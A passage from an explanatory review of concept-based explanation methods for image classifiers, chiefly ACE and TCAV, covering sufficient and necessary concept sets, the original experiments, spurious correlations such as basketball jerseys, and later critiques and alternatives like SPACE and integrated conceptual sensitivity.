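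When either the wheel or the logo is enough for a correct prediction, neither is necessary, because the network is still right if only one is removed. Together they are all the evidence, but removing them one at a time would suggest that nothing in the picture matters. This case conflicts with Ghorbani and colleagues' requirement that an important concept be necessary for the correct prediction.

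Dabkowski and Gal preferred a single region that is both sufficient and destroying. Kelly and Chockler compute sets of pixels with both properties and call them complete. In the example, the smallest set of concepts with both properties is {wheel, logo} in both cases. This set correctly leaves out asphalt, but it doesn't show whether the network can use either clue or needs both. To see that, one has to look at SSC and SDC separately.

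Real pictures do contain backup evidence of this kind. In *One Explanation is Not Enough*, Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020) divided each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures into a 7 × 7 grid of patches. They searched for minimal sets of patches on which VGG, an image network from 2014, kept at least 90% of its confidence in the full picture. About 80% of the pictures had such a set with at most ten patches, or about a fifth of the area. In one photograph of a goldfinch, three different regions were each enough for a confident, correct classification.

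A substantial minority of pictures has more than one sufficient region, but the exact share is unclear. Shitole and colleagues report an average of 1.87 non-overlapping sufficient regions per picture from their widest search. But their breakdown of the same search shows only one region for 79% of pictures and two or more for about 18%, which implies an average of about 1.2.

Canizales and colleagues found far more alternatives in 2026, using concepts instead of patches. They hid concepts by editing a network's activations, without changing any pixels. For cars that a ResNet18 network classified correctly, one of their searches found an average of 548 minimal sufficient sets per picture. The search used a vocabulary of 300 words, which probably includes some near-synonyms, so not all of these sets represent different evidence.

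ACE can create backups in the same way, by splitting one thing into several concepts. In one class, Ghorbani and colleagues found separate concepts for wavy, calm and shiny ocean surfaces, all with similarly high TCAV scores. If a picture contains two of these and some water is enough for the network's prediction, removing one leaves the other in place. The SDC count then goes up, even though the network may treat these concepts alike.

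### Why the two sizes are linked

The swap between 1 and 2 in the example follows from a general rule, provided that adding a concept never hurts. In symbols, this assumption, known as monotonicity, is that $v_x(S) \le v_x(T)$ whenever *T* contains all of *S*. The rule is:

*A set D destroys the prediction exactly if it shares at least one concept with every sufficient set.*

The proof has two parts.

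1. Suppose *D* shares a concept with every sufficient set. The remaining concepts, $C \setminus D$, share nothing with *D*, so they can't be a sufficient set. Hence $v_x(C \setminus D) = 0$, and *D* destroys the prediction.
2. Suppose *D* misses some sufficient set *S* entirely. Then all of *S* is still visible after removing *D*. Since adding concepts to *S* never hurts, $v_x(C \setminus D) \ge v_x(S) = 1$. The network is still right, so *D* doesn't destroy the prediction.

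A hitting set is a set that shares at least one member with each of several other sets. The SDC is therefore the smallest hitting set of all the sufficient sets, which is why it grows with the number of backups. If a picture has three sufficient sets, no two of which share a concept, at least three concepts must be removed. If removing one concept is enough, that concept must belong to every sufficient set.

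Hitting sets also explain why the exact minimum is hard to compute. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) notes that calculating the smallest hitting set is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in all cases, although modern solvers can often find one in practice.

The rule is older than concept-based explanation. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, proved a version for features of any classifier that can be written as logical formulas. They built on Raymond Reiter's work on diagnosis in the 1980s. They call minimal sufficient sets abductive explanations, and minimal sets that can change the prediction contrastive explanations. Their version doesn't need monotonicity, because their sufficient sets must guarantee the prediction whatever values the other features take. ACE needs monotonicity because it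 only checks what happens when the other concepts are hidden.

*On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives a small example of a classifier with three yes-or-no inputs. The classifier outputs 1 if the first two inputs are both 1 or if the third is 1, so it outputs 0 for the input (1, 0, 0). Keeping the second and third inputs at 0 guarantees this output, and changing either one to 1 changes it. These two inputs correspond to the wheel and logo in the case where both are needed, and the first input corresponds to asphalt.

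Another consequence is that, under monotonicity, a concept belongs to some minimal sufficient set exactly if it belongs to some minimal destroying set. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) states this result for features. Let *c* be a concept in a minimal sufficient set *S*. The other concepts in *S* aren't sufficient on their own, so hiding everything except them destroys the prediction. Some subset of the hidden concepts is therefore a minimal destroying set. This subset must share a concept with *S*, and *c* is the only concept in *S* that was hidden, so the subset contains *c*. The same argument works in the other direction.

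So asphalt, which belongs to no minimal sufficient set, belongs to no minimal destroying set either. But a concept can matter without appearing in the SSC. Suppose a wheel alone is enough, and so are a window and a logo together. The SSC is then {wheel}, which leaves out the logo even though the network can use it when the wheel is hidden.

### When adding a concept hurts

Real image classifiers don't always satisfy monotonicity. Kelly and Chockler found a small set of pixels from a photograph of a ladybug that ResNet50 labels "ladybug". When they revealed 10 or 20 more pixels (the paper gives both figures), the label changed to "eft", a young newt. ResNet50 labels the complete photograph "ladybug" again.

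Dabkowski and Gal also found a hint of this. GoogLeNet's average error, measured as cross-entropy loss, was about 1.37 for whole ImageNet pictures and 1.34 for their central halves. Most ImageNet pictures have a large object in the centre, so the edges may add more distraction than evidence. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removal, though, because the researchers also enlarged each crop to the network's input size. In the experiments of *Sparse Subspace Clustering for Concept Discovery*, removing the last concept raised accuracy slightly.

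This breaks the rule if, for example, the network labels the wheel alone "police van", the wheel on asphalt "sports car", and the full picture "police van". Removing the logo leaves the wheel and asphalt, so the prediction becomes wrong. The logo is therefore a destroying set of size 1, although it isn't part of the sufficient set {wheel}. The first half of the proof still holds, but the second half fails because adding asphalt to the wheel makes the prediction wrong. The SDC test would then treat the logo as evidence for "police van", when its role is to offset the misleading asphalt.

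The insertion test also becomes harder to interpret, because adding a concept can make a correct classification wrong. If the concepts are added in the order wheel, asphalt, logo, the network is right after the first, wrong after the second, and right again after the third. The count *a*(*x*) stops at the first correct answer, while the accuracy curve drops at the second step.

Canizales and colleagues measured how often this happens with their concepts. For each of several groups of pictures, they took the 50 minimal sufficient sets that applied most widely and added ten random concepts to each, one by one. The prediction stayed the same in 53% to 99% of the checks, depending on the network and the group. They see this as support for assuming monotonicity in a probabilistic sense. That seems fair for the groups near 99%, but at 53% the assumption fails almost as often as it holds.

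Minimal destroying sets are less of a problem because hiding the entire set is a valid check even without monotonicity, as Canizales and colleagues prove. If hiding only part of the set changed the prediction, that part would be a smaller destroying set, so the original set wouldn't be minimal.

### Stronger kinds of necessity

*Instance-wise or Class-wise?* (2021) describes SDC as a test that reflects the necessity of the concepts for a model's decision. This is true of the whole set only in a limited sense, and it doesn't follow for each concept in it. A concept *c* is necessary in a picture if removing it alone causes an error, so that $v_x(C \setminus \{c\}) = 0$. If such a concept exists, the SDC has size 1, so no single concept is necessary when the SDC is larger.

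The terms used in the logical literature can obscure this. *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* (2022) uses "necessary reason" for a minimal set of facts that would change a decision if altered in the right way. Its example, a decision about an applicant, has three such sets: the failed interview; the low SAT score and the failed essay; and the medium grade average and the failed essay. By the hitting-set rule, the minimal sufficient sets are the interview with the essay, and the interview with the SAT score and grades. The interview is in both, so it is necessary by itself. The essay is in two of the three "necessary reasons", but it isn't necessary by itself, because the interview, SAT score and grades are sufficient without it.

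### Stronger kinds of sufficiency

There are at least three levels of sufficiency, and the insertion test checks only the lowest. If *S* is a set of concepts from picture *x*:

- **The insertion test:** the network is right when only *S* is visible.
- **Deletion sufficiency:** the network is right for every version of the picture that shows at least *S*, whatever else of the picture is hidden.
- **Sufficiency across all inputs:** the network gives the same class to every input that contains *S*, including entirely different pictures.

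The ladybug pixels pass at the first level but fail at the second. The two levels are equivalent if adding concepts never makes a correct prediction wrong.

Weinbauer, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations*, prove that deletion sufficiency is strictly weaker than sufficiency across all inputs. An explanation that guarantees the class for every input also guarantees it for reduced versions of one input, but the reverse isn't true. Their counterexample is a classifier that decides whether a network of points and lines is connected. If the explanation is the whole of a connected network, it is deletion sufficient, because no partial version of the network contains it. But adding an isolated point creates a larger network that contains the same explanation and isn't connected.

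The whole input is always deletion sufficient, for any classifier, so only a small deletion-sufficient explanation can be informative. Even a small one can be uninformative. A network without loops stays free of loops when parts of it are removed, so a single point is a deletion-sufficient explanation for the class "no loops". Similarly, Kelly and Chockler note that if a classifier assigns a completely masked picture to the class being explained, the minimal explanation is the empty set.

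For some kinds of data, no classifier that fits the labels can have explanations that are sufficient across all inputs. For example, the word "great" may be a complete, positive review, but it is also part of "not great", which is negative. Weinbauer and colleagues looked for such conflicts in ten datasets of molecules, proteins and text, and found them in nine. In one dataset of 183 molecules, 14% were part of another molecule with a different label. In a dataset of sentences and phrases labelled by sentiment, the figure was 21%, partly because many entries are fragments of others.

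Pictures of a fixed size avoid this problem, because one complete picture can't contain a different one. The whole picture is therefore a sufficient explanation even in the strongest sense, but a part of it usually isn't. If a wheel passes the insertion test for a police van, the network labels the picture a police van when everything except the wheel is hidden. But a photograph of a sports car also contains wheels, and the network may correctly label it a sports car.

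The problem returns with ACE, which describes pictures only by the concepts they contain. A picture of an ordinary van might contain a wheel, a window and asphalt, while a picture of a police van contains all of these and a logo. The first list is part of the second, just as "great" is part of "not great". If the network puts the two pictures in different classes, even the full list of concepts in the ordinary van's picture doesn't guarantee its class.

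## What did the original experiments find?

The insertion and deletion tests treat each concept as a unit, which makes sense only if its segments belong together. Ghorbani and colleagues therefore tested ACE's concepts on people as well as on the network. All the experiments date from 2019 and concern Inception-V3.

### Can people recognise the concepts?

The researchers tested coherency with an intruder task borrowed from research on topic models (programs that sort words into themes). Thirty participants saw six images at a time and tried to pick the one that was conceptually different. Fifteen questions used ACE's concepts, fifteen used hand-labelled concepts from the Broden dataset, and four more were for practice and were not counted.

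On average, participants correctly answered 14.9 of the 15 questions about ACE's concepts (99%) and 14.6 of the 15 about hand-labelled concepts (97%). Guessing would give 2.5. The averages amount to about 3 wrong answers out of 450 for ACE and 12 out of 450 for the hand-labelled concepts, so a single confusing hand-labelled question could account for the difference.

Nearly everyone scored close to the maximum, so the task was too easy to show which concepts are more coherent. The difficulty depends on the intruder. A wheel stands out among patches of zebra stripes, but a patch of calm sea would be harder to spot among patches of wavy sea. ACE also had an advantage because it keeps only the 40 segments closest to each cluster's centre, which makes its examples unusually uniform.

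To test whether the concepts were meaningful, Ghorbani and colleagues gave 30 participants another 15 questions, again after four practice questions. Each question offered four segments of one concept, shown with the pictures they came from, and four random segments from the same class. Participants chose the more meaningful option and then described it in one word.

Participants chose the concept over four random segments 95.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is weaker evidence of meaning than it seems, because the choice may mostly measure coherency again. Four similar segments look more like a deliberate group than four random ones, even to someone who doesn't know what the group represents.

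The one-word descriptions are more informative. On average, 56% of participants used the most common word for a concept or a synonym of it, and 77% used one of the two most common words. In the paper's example, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head". Agreement was higher than average in this example, but the two groups still disagreed about whether the concept was a whole person or only a part.

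The first NeurIPS reviewer of Ghorbani and colleagues' paper found the results convincing but asked how similar the participants' descriptions were. The researchers replied that two participants gave the same answer to 5.8 of the 15 questions on average, or 39%. This is consistent with 56% of people using the same word for a concept. If 56% use one word and 21% use another, the probability that two random people both choose the first is 0.56² = 31%, and the probability that both choose the second is 0.21² = 4%. Matches on rarer words, and differences between easy and hard concepts, can account for the rest.

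It is hard to tell whether 39% is good, because nobody named the hand-labelled concepts for comparison. People might disagree just as often about a clear picture of a wheel, which some would call "tyre" and others "car". Participants could also have used the pictures around the segments to find a word, although a segment is supposed to be meaningful on its own.

Neither study tested whether the concepts help people understand the network. Participants judged only the pictures, so their answers did not depend on whether Inception-V3 used the concepts. *VisionLogic* (2025) later included ACE in a study where 465 people tried to predict a classifier's output.

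### Adding and removing the top five concepts

In the SSC and SDC tests on 1,000 pictures, Inception-V3 reached about 80% of its original accuracy with only the top five concepts visible. For example, if it classified 75% of the complete pictures correctly, it would classify about 60% correctly from five concepts. When the researchers removed the top five concepts instead, the network misclassified more than 80% of the pictures it had previously got right.

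If the top five concepts are sufficient for 80% of the pictures that the network originally got right, and removing them destroys the correct prediction for 80%, then both are true for at least 60% of those pictures. This assumes that removing the other concepts corrected few predictions that were originally wrong. So for most of these pictures, the network could predict correctly from the top five concepts but not from the remaining ones.

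Ordering the concepts by ACE's ranking had a larger effect than ordering them randomly, and reversing the ranking had the smallest effect. The published paper shows this only as curves, but an earlier draft, in which Ghorbani and colleagues called the method DTCAV, gives some numbers, including an accuracy of only 20% for the lowest-ranked concepts.

The results for the top five concepts also differ between the draft and the published paper. Adding these concepts restored 90% of the original accuracy in the draft and 80% in the published paper, while removing them lowered accuracy by 60% to 70% in the draft and by more than 80% in the published paper. The researchers changed parts of the method between the versions, including the rules for keeping a cluster, which may explain the difference. The effect has the same direction in both versions, but its size seems to depend on details of the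 procedure.

These results support the ranking only broadly. Five concepts have the same joint effect in any order, so the figures for the top five don't show that the logo matters more than the wheel if both are among them. The experiment also used only about ten pictures for each of the 100 classes, so it provides little evidence about police vans in particular and better evidence about the average over all the classes.

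### What the controls leave out

The random and reversed orders control for the number of concepts removed but not for their area. Suppose the top five concepts for police vans cover half of a picture, and the bottom five cover a tenth. Removing the top five would probably do more damage even if all parts of the picture were equally useful to the network. A fairer control would remove random segments until they covered the same area as the top five.

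Area matters for the insertion test too. ACE produces at most 25 concepts per class, so five of them are at least a fifth of the list. Shitole and colleagues found that a fifth of a picture's area is often enough for a confident classification. They searched for the best patches in each picture, whereas ACE uses one ranking for the whole class, so ACE's result is still impressive. But many pictures contain so much redundant evidence that five well-placed concepts may be sufficient without being the ones the network normally relies on.

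The experiment also didn't compare ACE with a rival method. Random order is a control for the ranking, but not for how ACE finds concepts. The researchers could have ranked the same concepts by size, or by how close their segments are to the centre of the picture. A ranking by position would probably also beat random order, since the main object is usually in the middle. Without such comparisons, we can't tell how much of the result is due to TCAV.

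A subtler problem is that Inception-V3 defines the concepts, assigns new segments to them and supplies the predictions that test them. This is partly unavoidable, because the aim is to explain Inception-V3. But ACE compares segments at a layer near the end of the network, where the activations contain much information about the class. If a piece of white bonnet produces activations similar to those of a police logo, it is counted as "logo". Restoring every segment that the network processes like a police logo may well produce the prediction "police van", but that is weak evidence about actual logos.

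The human studies don't settle this, because they covered ACE's own examples of each concept, not the segments of new pictures. The new segments are probably messier, because the test has no step like ACE's for discarding outliers. Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*, add that filling and rescaling the segments introduces noise that distorts the model's predictions. They also criticise ACE for discarding segments and clusters without measuring the information lost.

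Asking people to label the segments in the test pictures would have removed the circularity. Using a second network to measure similarity would also have helped, although the concepts might then have fitted Inception-V3 less well.

### Stitching concepts together at random

In the insertion test, segments stay in their original positions, so five concepts can still show roughly how a van's parts are arranged. Ghorbani and colleagues therefore tested whether the network needs this arrangement by placing examples of each class's four most important concepts at random on a blank image. They made 100 such images per class.

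For 20 of the 100 classes, including zebras and ocean liners, Inception-V3 classified more than 80% of these stitched images correctly. For more than half of the classes, it got over 40% right. The paper mistakenly gives the chance level as 0.001%. A random guess among 1,000 classes has a 0.001 probability of being right, which is 0.1%. The correction hardly affects the argument, since 40% is still 400 times the chance level.

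The draft has a better control than random guessing, since a network might predict certain classes more often for any collage. Stitching together the five least important concepts gave a success rate of 1%, compared with an average of 39.6% for the most important ones. However, the researchers chose the number of important concepts separately for each class to maximise the success rate, which biases the comparison in favour of the important concepts. In the published version, they used four concepts for every class.

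In the draft, the success rate was close to zero for police vans, bullet trains and jinrikishas (rickshaws). ACE ranks tyres and police logos highly for police vans, but a jumble of such parts evidently wasn't enough for the network to recognise one. The researchers concluded that the network also needs the general structure of these pictures. That is plausible, but stitched images also lack a normal background and contain parts at odd relative sizes, and any of these differences could cause the failure.

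Shape may still have contributed to the successes, because stitching destroys the arrangement of the segments but leaves the shapes within them intact. ACE's coarsest segmentation divides a picture into 15 segments, each covering about 7% of it on average. A segment that size can contain a small object or a distinctive part of a large one, such as the spines of a lionfish.

### From texture bias to local shape

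Ghorbani and colleagues connected their result to two other findings of the time. In one, *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos and Michaelis (2018) used pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. When they gave a cat the skin of an elephant, a standard ResNet-50 network classified it as an Indian elephant with 64% confidence. People tended to classify the pictures by shape, and the networks by texture.

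Brendel and Bethge (2019) reported the other finding in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*. They built BagNet, a network that classifies a picture from small patches and ignores how they are arranged. With patches of 33 × 33 pixels, the right class was among BagNet's top five guesses for 87.6% of pictures. Such a patch covers about 2% of a 224 × 224 pixel input, roughly as much as a segment from the middle of ACE's three segmentations. BagNet's accuracy with patches of this size makes it less surprising that Inception-V3 can recognise a zebra from loose pieces of its coat.

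Later work has changed the interpretation, especially the part about texture. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue that the mixed pictures were unfair. The texture filled the background as well as the object, and it often included outlines and other bits of shape. Instead of setting shape against texture, they suppressed one at a time in 800 pictures and measured how much of its accuracy a standard ResNet-50 retained:

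| Change to the picture | What it mainly disrupts | Accuracy retained |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothing surfaces while preserving edges | Texture | 80% |
| Shuffling a 3 × 3 grid of tiles | Overall shape | 83% |
| Shuffling a 6 × 6 grid of tiles | Local shape | 28% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape, such as the outline of a part. This fits the stitching test, because the stitched images preserve small parts and lose only their arrangement. But the dependence on local shape is not inevitable, since a ResNet-50 with a more modern training procedure retained 62% of its accuracy with the 6 × 6 grid, compared with 76% for people.

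Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found further problems with the mixed pictures. Many are hard even for people to recognise. Researchers had also usually counted only answers from a short list of classes. When Kim and colleagues allowed all of ImageNet's classes, the convolutional networks they tested gave the shape's class 4% of the time and the texture's 21%. Most answers matched neither, so the pictures are a poor basis for measuring whether a network relies more on shape or texture.

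Some newer models are also much better at using the arrangement of parts. Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, tested 86 models on pairs of pictures made of the same 16 patches. The patches might show a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in the other. A model scores only if it recognises both, so it can't score using the patches alone.

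BagNets scored near chance, which is below 2%. A vision transformer (a newer type of network) trained on ImageNet labels scored 24%. A transformer of the same size trained to match pictures with text scored 78%, although the two were about equally accurate on ImageNet. So we can't assume the stitching result holds for current models. It might still hold, because a model that can use the arrangement of parts may also recognise a zebra from its stripes alone.

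### The basketball jersey

Many of ACE's rankings for Inception-V3 are expected, such as the lettering on a police van ranking high and the asphalt below it ranking low. Others are more surprising. A carousel's lights rank above its seats, and the most important concept for "basketball" is the players' jerseys, not the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues found a jersey in 48 of 50 training pictures of basketball.

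Their explanation is that the network learned to use a correlation in the data to make predictions. Nearly every basketball picture in ImageNet contains a jersey, so jerseys help predict the class even though they are not part of the object. If this explanation is right, the network might miss a basketball on an empty court, or predict "basketball" for a picture of players in jerseys with no ball.

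But the count doesn't explain why jerseys rank above the ball. In the draft, the researchers say the ball is in every basketball picture, which would make it at least as common as jerseys. Two possible reasons are that ImageNet has classes for several other balls and that the TCAV score ignores the size of an effect. A concept that helps a little in every picture ranks above one that helps a lot in most pictures, so "most important" here may only mean "most consistently helpful".

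*ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy* (2017) had earlier reached a similar result with a different method and network. It ranked the segments of a basketball picture by their importance to ResNet-101. The segments showing a player's jersey and skin came first, followed by the ball. This was only one picture, but it makes ACE's finding less likely to be an artifact of its procedure.

"Jersey" may be the wrong name for the concept, according to the same study. About 53% of the training pictures for basketball included a Black person and 55% included a white person. Among the pictures that best represented the class for ResNet-101, 78% included a Black person and 44% included a white person. The researchers also found pairs of similar photographs online that differed mainly in the players' skin colour. In every pair, the network labelled the photograph with a Black person as "basketball" and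 gave the other a different label.

A segment of a jersey can easily include part of an arm or neck, so ACE's jersey concept could also contain some information about skin colour. Ghorbani and colleagues say the names they give concepts are their subjective interpretation. An analyst who sees jerseys in the examples may not think to check for skin colour.

A more direct test is to show a network pictures that contain the suspected clue but not the object. Ghorbani and colleagues did this only in part. Their stitched basketball images included jerseys, and Inception-V3 classified examples of them as basketball. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) used real photographs for 100 ImageNet classes. One set shows bird feeders without hummingbirds, and four classifiers labelled all ten example pictures "hummingbird". These are selected examples, so they show that the error happens but not how often.

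Clues of this kind are common in ImageNet. In *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022) took the five features in one network that best predicted each class and asked people whether each feature was part of the object. For 357 of the 1,000 classes, at least one feature was a separate object or part of the background, and for 15 classes all five were.

Models that handle both pictures and text have similar weaknesses. In *SpurLens* (2025), GPT-4o-mini was 17 percentage points less accurate at recognising American alligators in pictures without water. That was the largest gap among up to 32 candidate clues, so chance probably exaggerates it somewhat. Four other models had gaps of 4 to 25 points for alligators, but the clue with the largest effect varied. It was turtles for one model and lily pads for another.

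## Do ACE's concepts and rankings reflect the network or the procedure?

ACE involves many choices that don't depend on the network it explains, such as how to cut up the pictures, how to enlarge the pieces and how many clusters to form. If other reasonable choices give a different list of concepts, part of the list reflects the procedure. According to *Scalable Concept Extraction in Industry 4.0* (2023), the results of concept extraction depend heavily on which of the network's internal representations one uses, how one identifies concepts in it and how one scores their importance. ACE's results also depend on an earlier step, the division of the pictures into segments.

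### Segments cut without the network

SLIC divides a photograph into the same segments whichever network ACE is explaining, because ACE does not use the network until it compares the segments. If a network relies on the join between a van's bonnet and windscreen, and SLIC always cuts along that join, no later step can rejoin the two parts.

ACE is most likely to distort edges, because superpixel boundaries tend to follow them. Posada-Moreno, Kreisköther and colleagues (2023), in *Scale-Preserving Automatic Concept Extraction (SPACE)*, describe this problem in industrial inspection, where the defect is often an edge itself, such as a crack in concrete. A segment that ends at the crack shows the concrete on only one side. ACE then fills the area outside the segment with grey, which creates an edge that wasn't in the photograph.

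A network might use features that don't fit into a segment, such as the object being in the centre or the picture being slightly blurred, because they describe the whole picture. Ghorbani and colleagues concede that their results apply only to concepts made of groups of pixels, and that more abstract concepts may be hard to extract automatically.

ACE also takes its pictures from a labelled class, however the network classifies them. Fel, Picard and colleagues, in *CRAFT* (2023), instead collect the pictures that the network assigns to the class, including those it misclassifies, because they want to explain the model's decisions rather than the labellers'. Under this rule, the mislabelled tigers that distorted ACE's list for "tiger cat" would be included only if the network also classified them as tiger cats.

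### Enlarging and padding

With 80 segments per picture, the average segment covers 1.25% of the area. Stretching a roughly square segment of this size to fill the network's input magnifies it about nine times in each direction, so a small rivet takes up as much space as a wheel normally would. ACE's similarity measure suits networks that are robust to such changes in size, but many inspection systems are sensitive to size. They photograph every part from the same distance, and a hole may be harmless at one size and a defect at another.

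Posada-Moreno and colleagues raise a further objection, which affects the ranking. ACE enlarges the segments that define a concept and surrounds them with grey, but the random pictures TCAV contrasts them with are complete photographs. The linear classifier can therefore separate the two sets partly by the grey and the magnification, which have nothing to do with the concept.

Roughly speaking, each concept activation vector then has a part that comes from the processing, $d_{\text{proc}}$, and a part that comes from the concept, $d_C$. The sensitivity of the class score is the sum of their effects:

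$$S_C(x) \approx \nabla h \cdot d_{\text{proc}} + \nabla h \cdot d_C$$

The first term is about the same for every concept. Suppose it is −0.5 in a typical picture of cracked concrete, and the crack itself contributes +0.3. The sum is −0.2, so the crack appears to count against the class "cracked". The obvious remedy is to process the random pictures the same way as the segments.

### A version that keeps the scale

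SPACE applies this remedy and also avoids enlargement. It cuts each picture into a grid of equal squares and uses the heatmap method Grad-CAM to select the 10% of squares that matter most for the class. It then tiles copies of each selected square to fill the network's input, so every detail keeps its original size. SPACE clusters the tiled images by their activations with OPTICS, an algorithm that determines the number of clusters itself. It then calculates TCAV scores, using tiled squares from other classes as the random pictures.

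Posada-Moreno and colleagues compared SPACE with ACE on networks that inspect metal nuts, castings and concrete. The labels depended on a known defect in each case, and the networks had test accuracies of 99.9% to 100%. The table shows what the two methods found in a few example runs.

| Parts | Defect | SPACE | ACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | Cracks | One concept per run, showing cracks, with a score of 1.0 | 80% of concepts showed intact concrete, and no score was above 0.61 |
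| Metal nuts | Coloured marks | Found the marks with large and small squares | Found red marks with 15 or 200 segments per picture, but not with 50 |
| Castings | Pinholes | Pinholes were among the top two concepts | No concept specifically showed pinholes |

The result on concrete is the most damaging for ACE, because cracks are the only notable difference between the two classes. ACE found some concepts that contained cracks, but most of them scored close to 0. Such low scores would be expected if the vectors partly reflect the processing, though the experiment doesn't separate this cause from the cutting and enlarging. The result on nuts shows a different weakness, because changing the number of segments was enough to make the relevant concept disappear.

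In a larger comparison on the concrete and nuts data, the researchers trained three types of network ten times each and counted the relevant concepts, meaning those that matched the defect. On the nuts, ACE's original three-level segmentation gave about ten usable concepts on average, half of them relevant. Some versions of SPACE gave a single concept, which was relevant.

These comparisons favour SPACE in several ways. Its developers chose tasks where scale matters and decided by eye which concepts were relevant. They also counted a concept as a success if it matched the intended task, which isn't the same as matching what the network uses. Their own castings show the difference. SPACE found that the network also relied on a yellow line and on letters on the back of the part, and an expert explained that the defective parts had come from a different mould. These concepts were the most useful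 discovery in the study, but they would lower SPACE's score for relevance. (ACE found the yellow line too.)

Tiling also produces images unlike a normal casting. With a nine-by-nine grid, the network receives 81 copies of the same pinhole with a visible seam around each one. Posada-Moreno and colleagues advise against using SPACE if the images already contain features that resemble these seams.

### Clusters and filters

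K-means puts every segment into exactly one cluster. A segment showing a wheel on asphalt can therefore be an example of "wheel" or "asphalt", but not both. Fel, Picard and colleagues list this among ACE's limitations, along with the information lost when ACE discards outliers.

In *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020) point out that ACE also loses information about the segments it keeps, because it replaces each one with the centre of its cluster. ACE's concepts cannot easily be turned back into a prediction, so it is hard to tell how much these losses matter.

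K-means can split one concept in two. For example, a patch of faint stripes might produce the activations (2, 1) and a patch of strong stripes (6, 3). Both lie in the same direction from zero, which suggests that they show different amounts of the same concept. But k-means groups activations by distance, and these two are about 4.5 apart, so it may put them in different clusters.

This might be one reason for duplicates such as ACE's three ocean concepts. Ghorbani and colleagues leave open whether the network represents wavy, calm and shiny water differently or whether ACE should have merged them. If the network treats them differently, ACE is right to keep three concepts, even if a person would call them all "ocean".

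The researchers also report that ACE occasionally returns clusters with no clear theme. They attribute these clusters either to errors in the segmentation, clustering or similarity measure, or to the possibility that the network represents some things similarly that people don't see as alike.

The researchers' defence is that no incoherent concept was among the five most important for any of the 100 classes. This is reassuring for users who look only at the top of the list, although the researchers judged coherence themselves. It is weaker evidence about the network, because a jumble of segments tends not to give a stable concept activation vector and so may score low even if the network relies on something in those segments.

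### Would other pictures give the same concepts?

ACE finds its concepts in 50 training pictures per class. A NeurIPS (2019) reviewer asked whether the number of pictures needed depends on the dataset. It probably does, since ImageNet's pictures of a class are often similar. Tests on 1,000 validation pictures give some evidence that the concepts carry over to new pictures, because removing the top five caused most predictions to fail. But ACE assigns every new segment to its nearest concept, however poor the match, so these tests can't show that new pictures contain the same concepts.

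A more direct check is to repeat the discovery on different pictures. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023) did this for k-means, though not for ACE as a whole, in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*. They ran it on separate subsets of 1,000 images from each of ten ImageNet classes, matched the resulting concepts and compared their directions. K-means was the most stable of three methods. On ResNet50, its instability score was 0.08, compared with 0.14 and 0.38 for the other two.

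So clustering is probably not the main source of instability when there is plenty of data, but the result is weaker evidence about samples of 50 pictures. The researchers also used the layer just before the output, where pictures of one class have similar activations and no activation is negative. Any two cluster centres there will point in fairly similar directions, which makes it easier for k-means to appear stable.

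### What the ranking leaves out

Even with perfect concepts, ACE could rank them badly, because the TCAV score does not depend on the size of an effect. The table uses invented numbers for ten pictures of police vans to show how much this can matter.

| Concept | Effect of a small step on the class score | TCAV score | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asphalt | +0.01 in all ten pictures | 1.0 | +0.01 |
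| Logo | +2 in six pictures, −0.1 in four | 0.6 | +1.16 |

ACE would rank asphalt first, although the logo's average effect is 116 times larger. Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021) explain in *Best of both worlds* that TCAV uses the sign of the derivative because the size has no natural scale for comparisons. Been Kim and James Wexler, who co-wrote that paper, had also worked on ACE.

Taking the average effect would fix this example but not a second problem, known as saturation: the class score may already have levelled off, so that a tiny step no longer changes it. Suppose that *w* and *l* are the amounts of wheel and logo in a picture, and that the class score is

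$$h = 10 \cdot \min(1,\, w + l)$$

In a picture with *w* = 1 and *l* = 1, the score is 10. Adding a little more wheel or logo doesn't change the score, so both derivatives are 0. If all the pictures are like this one, both concepts get a TCAV score of 0, which people would normally read as evidence against the class. The concepts score low because each is a backup for the other, yet removing both would cut the class score from 10 to 0.

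Real networks often level off more gradually, which can have the opposite effect. The derivative is tiny but still positive, so the TCAV score stays at 1.0. If the derivative is small enough for noise to change its sign, the score could take almost any value. Fel, Picard and colleagues add that derivatives in large networks are noisy, and noisier the further a layer is from the output.

Schrouff and colleagues' solution is to measure the slope along the whole path from a neutral starting point $a'$, such as the activations of a black image, to the picture's activations $a$:

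$$ICS_C = \big((a - a') \cdot v_C\big) \int_0^1 \nabla h\big(a' + \alpha (a - a')\big) \cdot v_C \; d\alpha$$

They call this integrated conceptual sensitivity (ICS). In the example, the path goes from no wheel and no logo to the full amount of both. The slope for the wheel is 10 along the first half and 0 along the second, so its average is 5. The logo also gets 5, and together they account for the full score of 10. One drawback is that the result depends on the starting point, as it does for integrated gradients, the heatmap method ICS is based on.

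### Tests with a known answer

Testing whether TCAV gives false alarms requires a network that clearly doesn't use a certain concept. Schrouff and colleagues made noisy pictures of bars that were red or green and horizontal or vertical, with no link between colour and direction. They trained a small network to identify the direction, and it made no mistakes on the test pictures. Colour was useless for this task, but TCAV gave a significant result for colour in two of the network's three layers.

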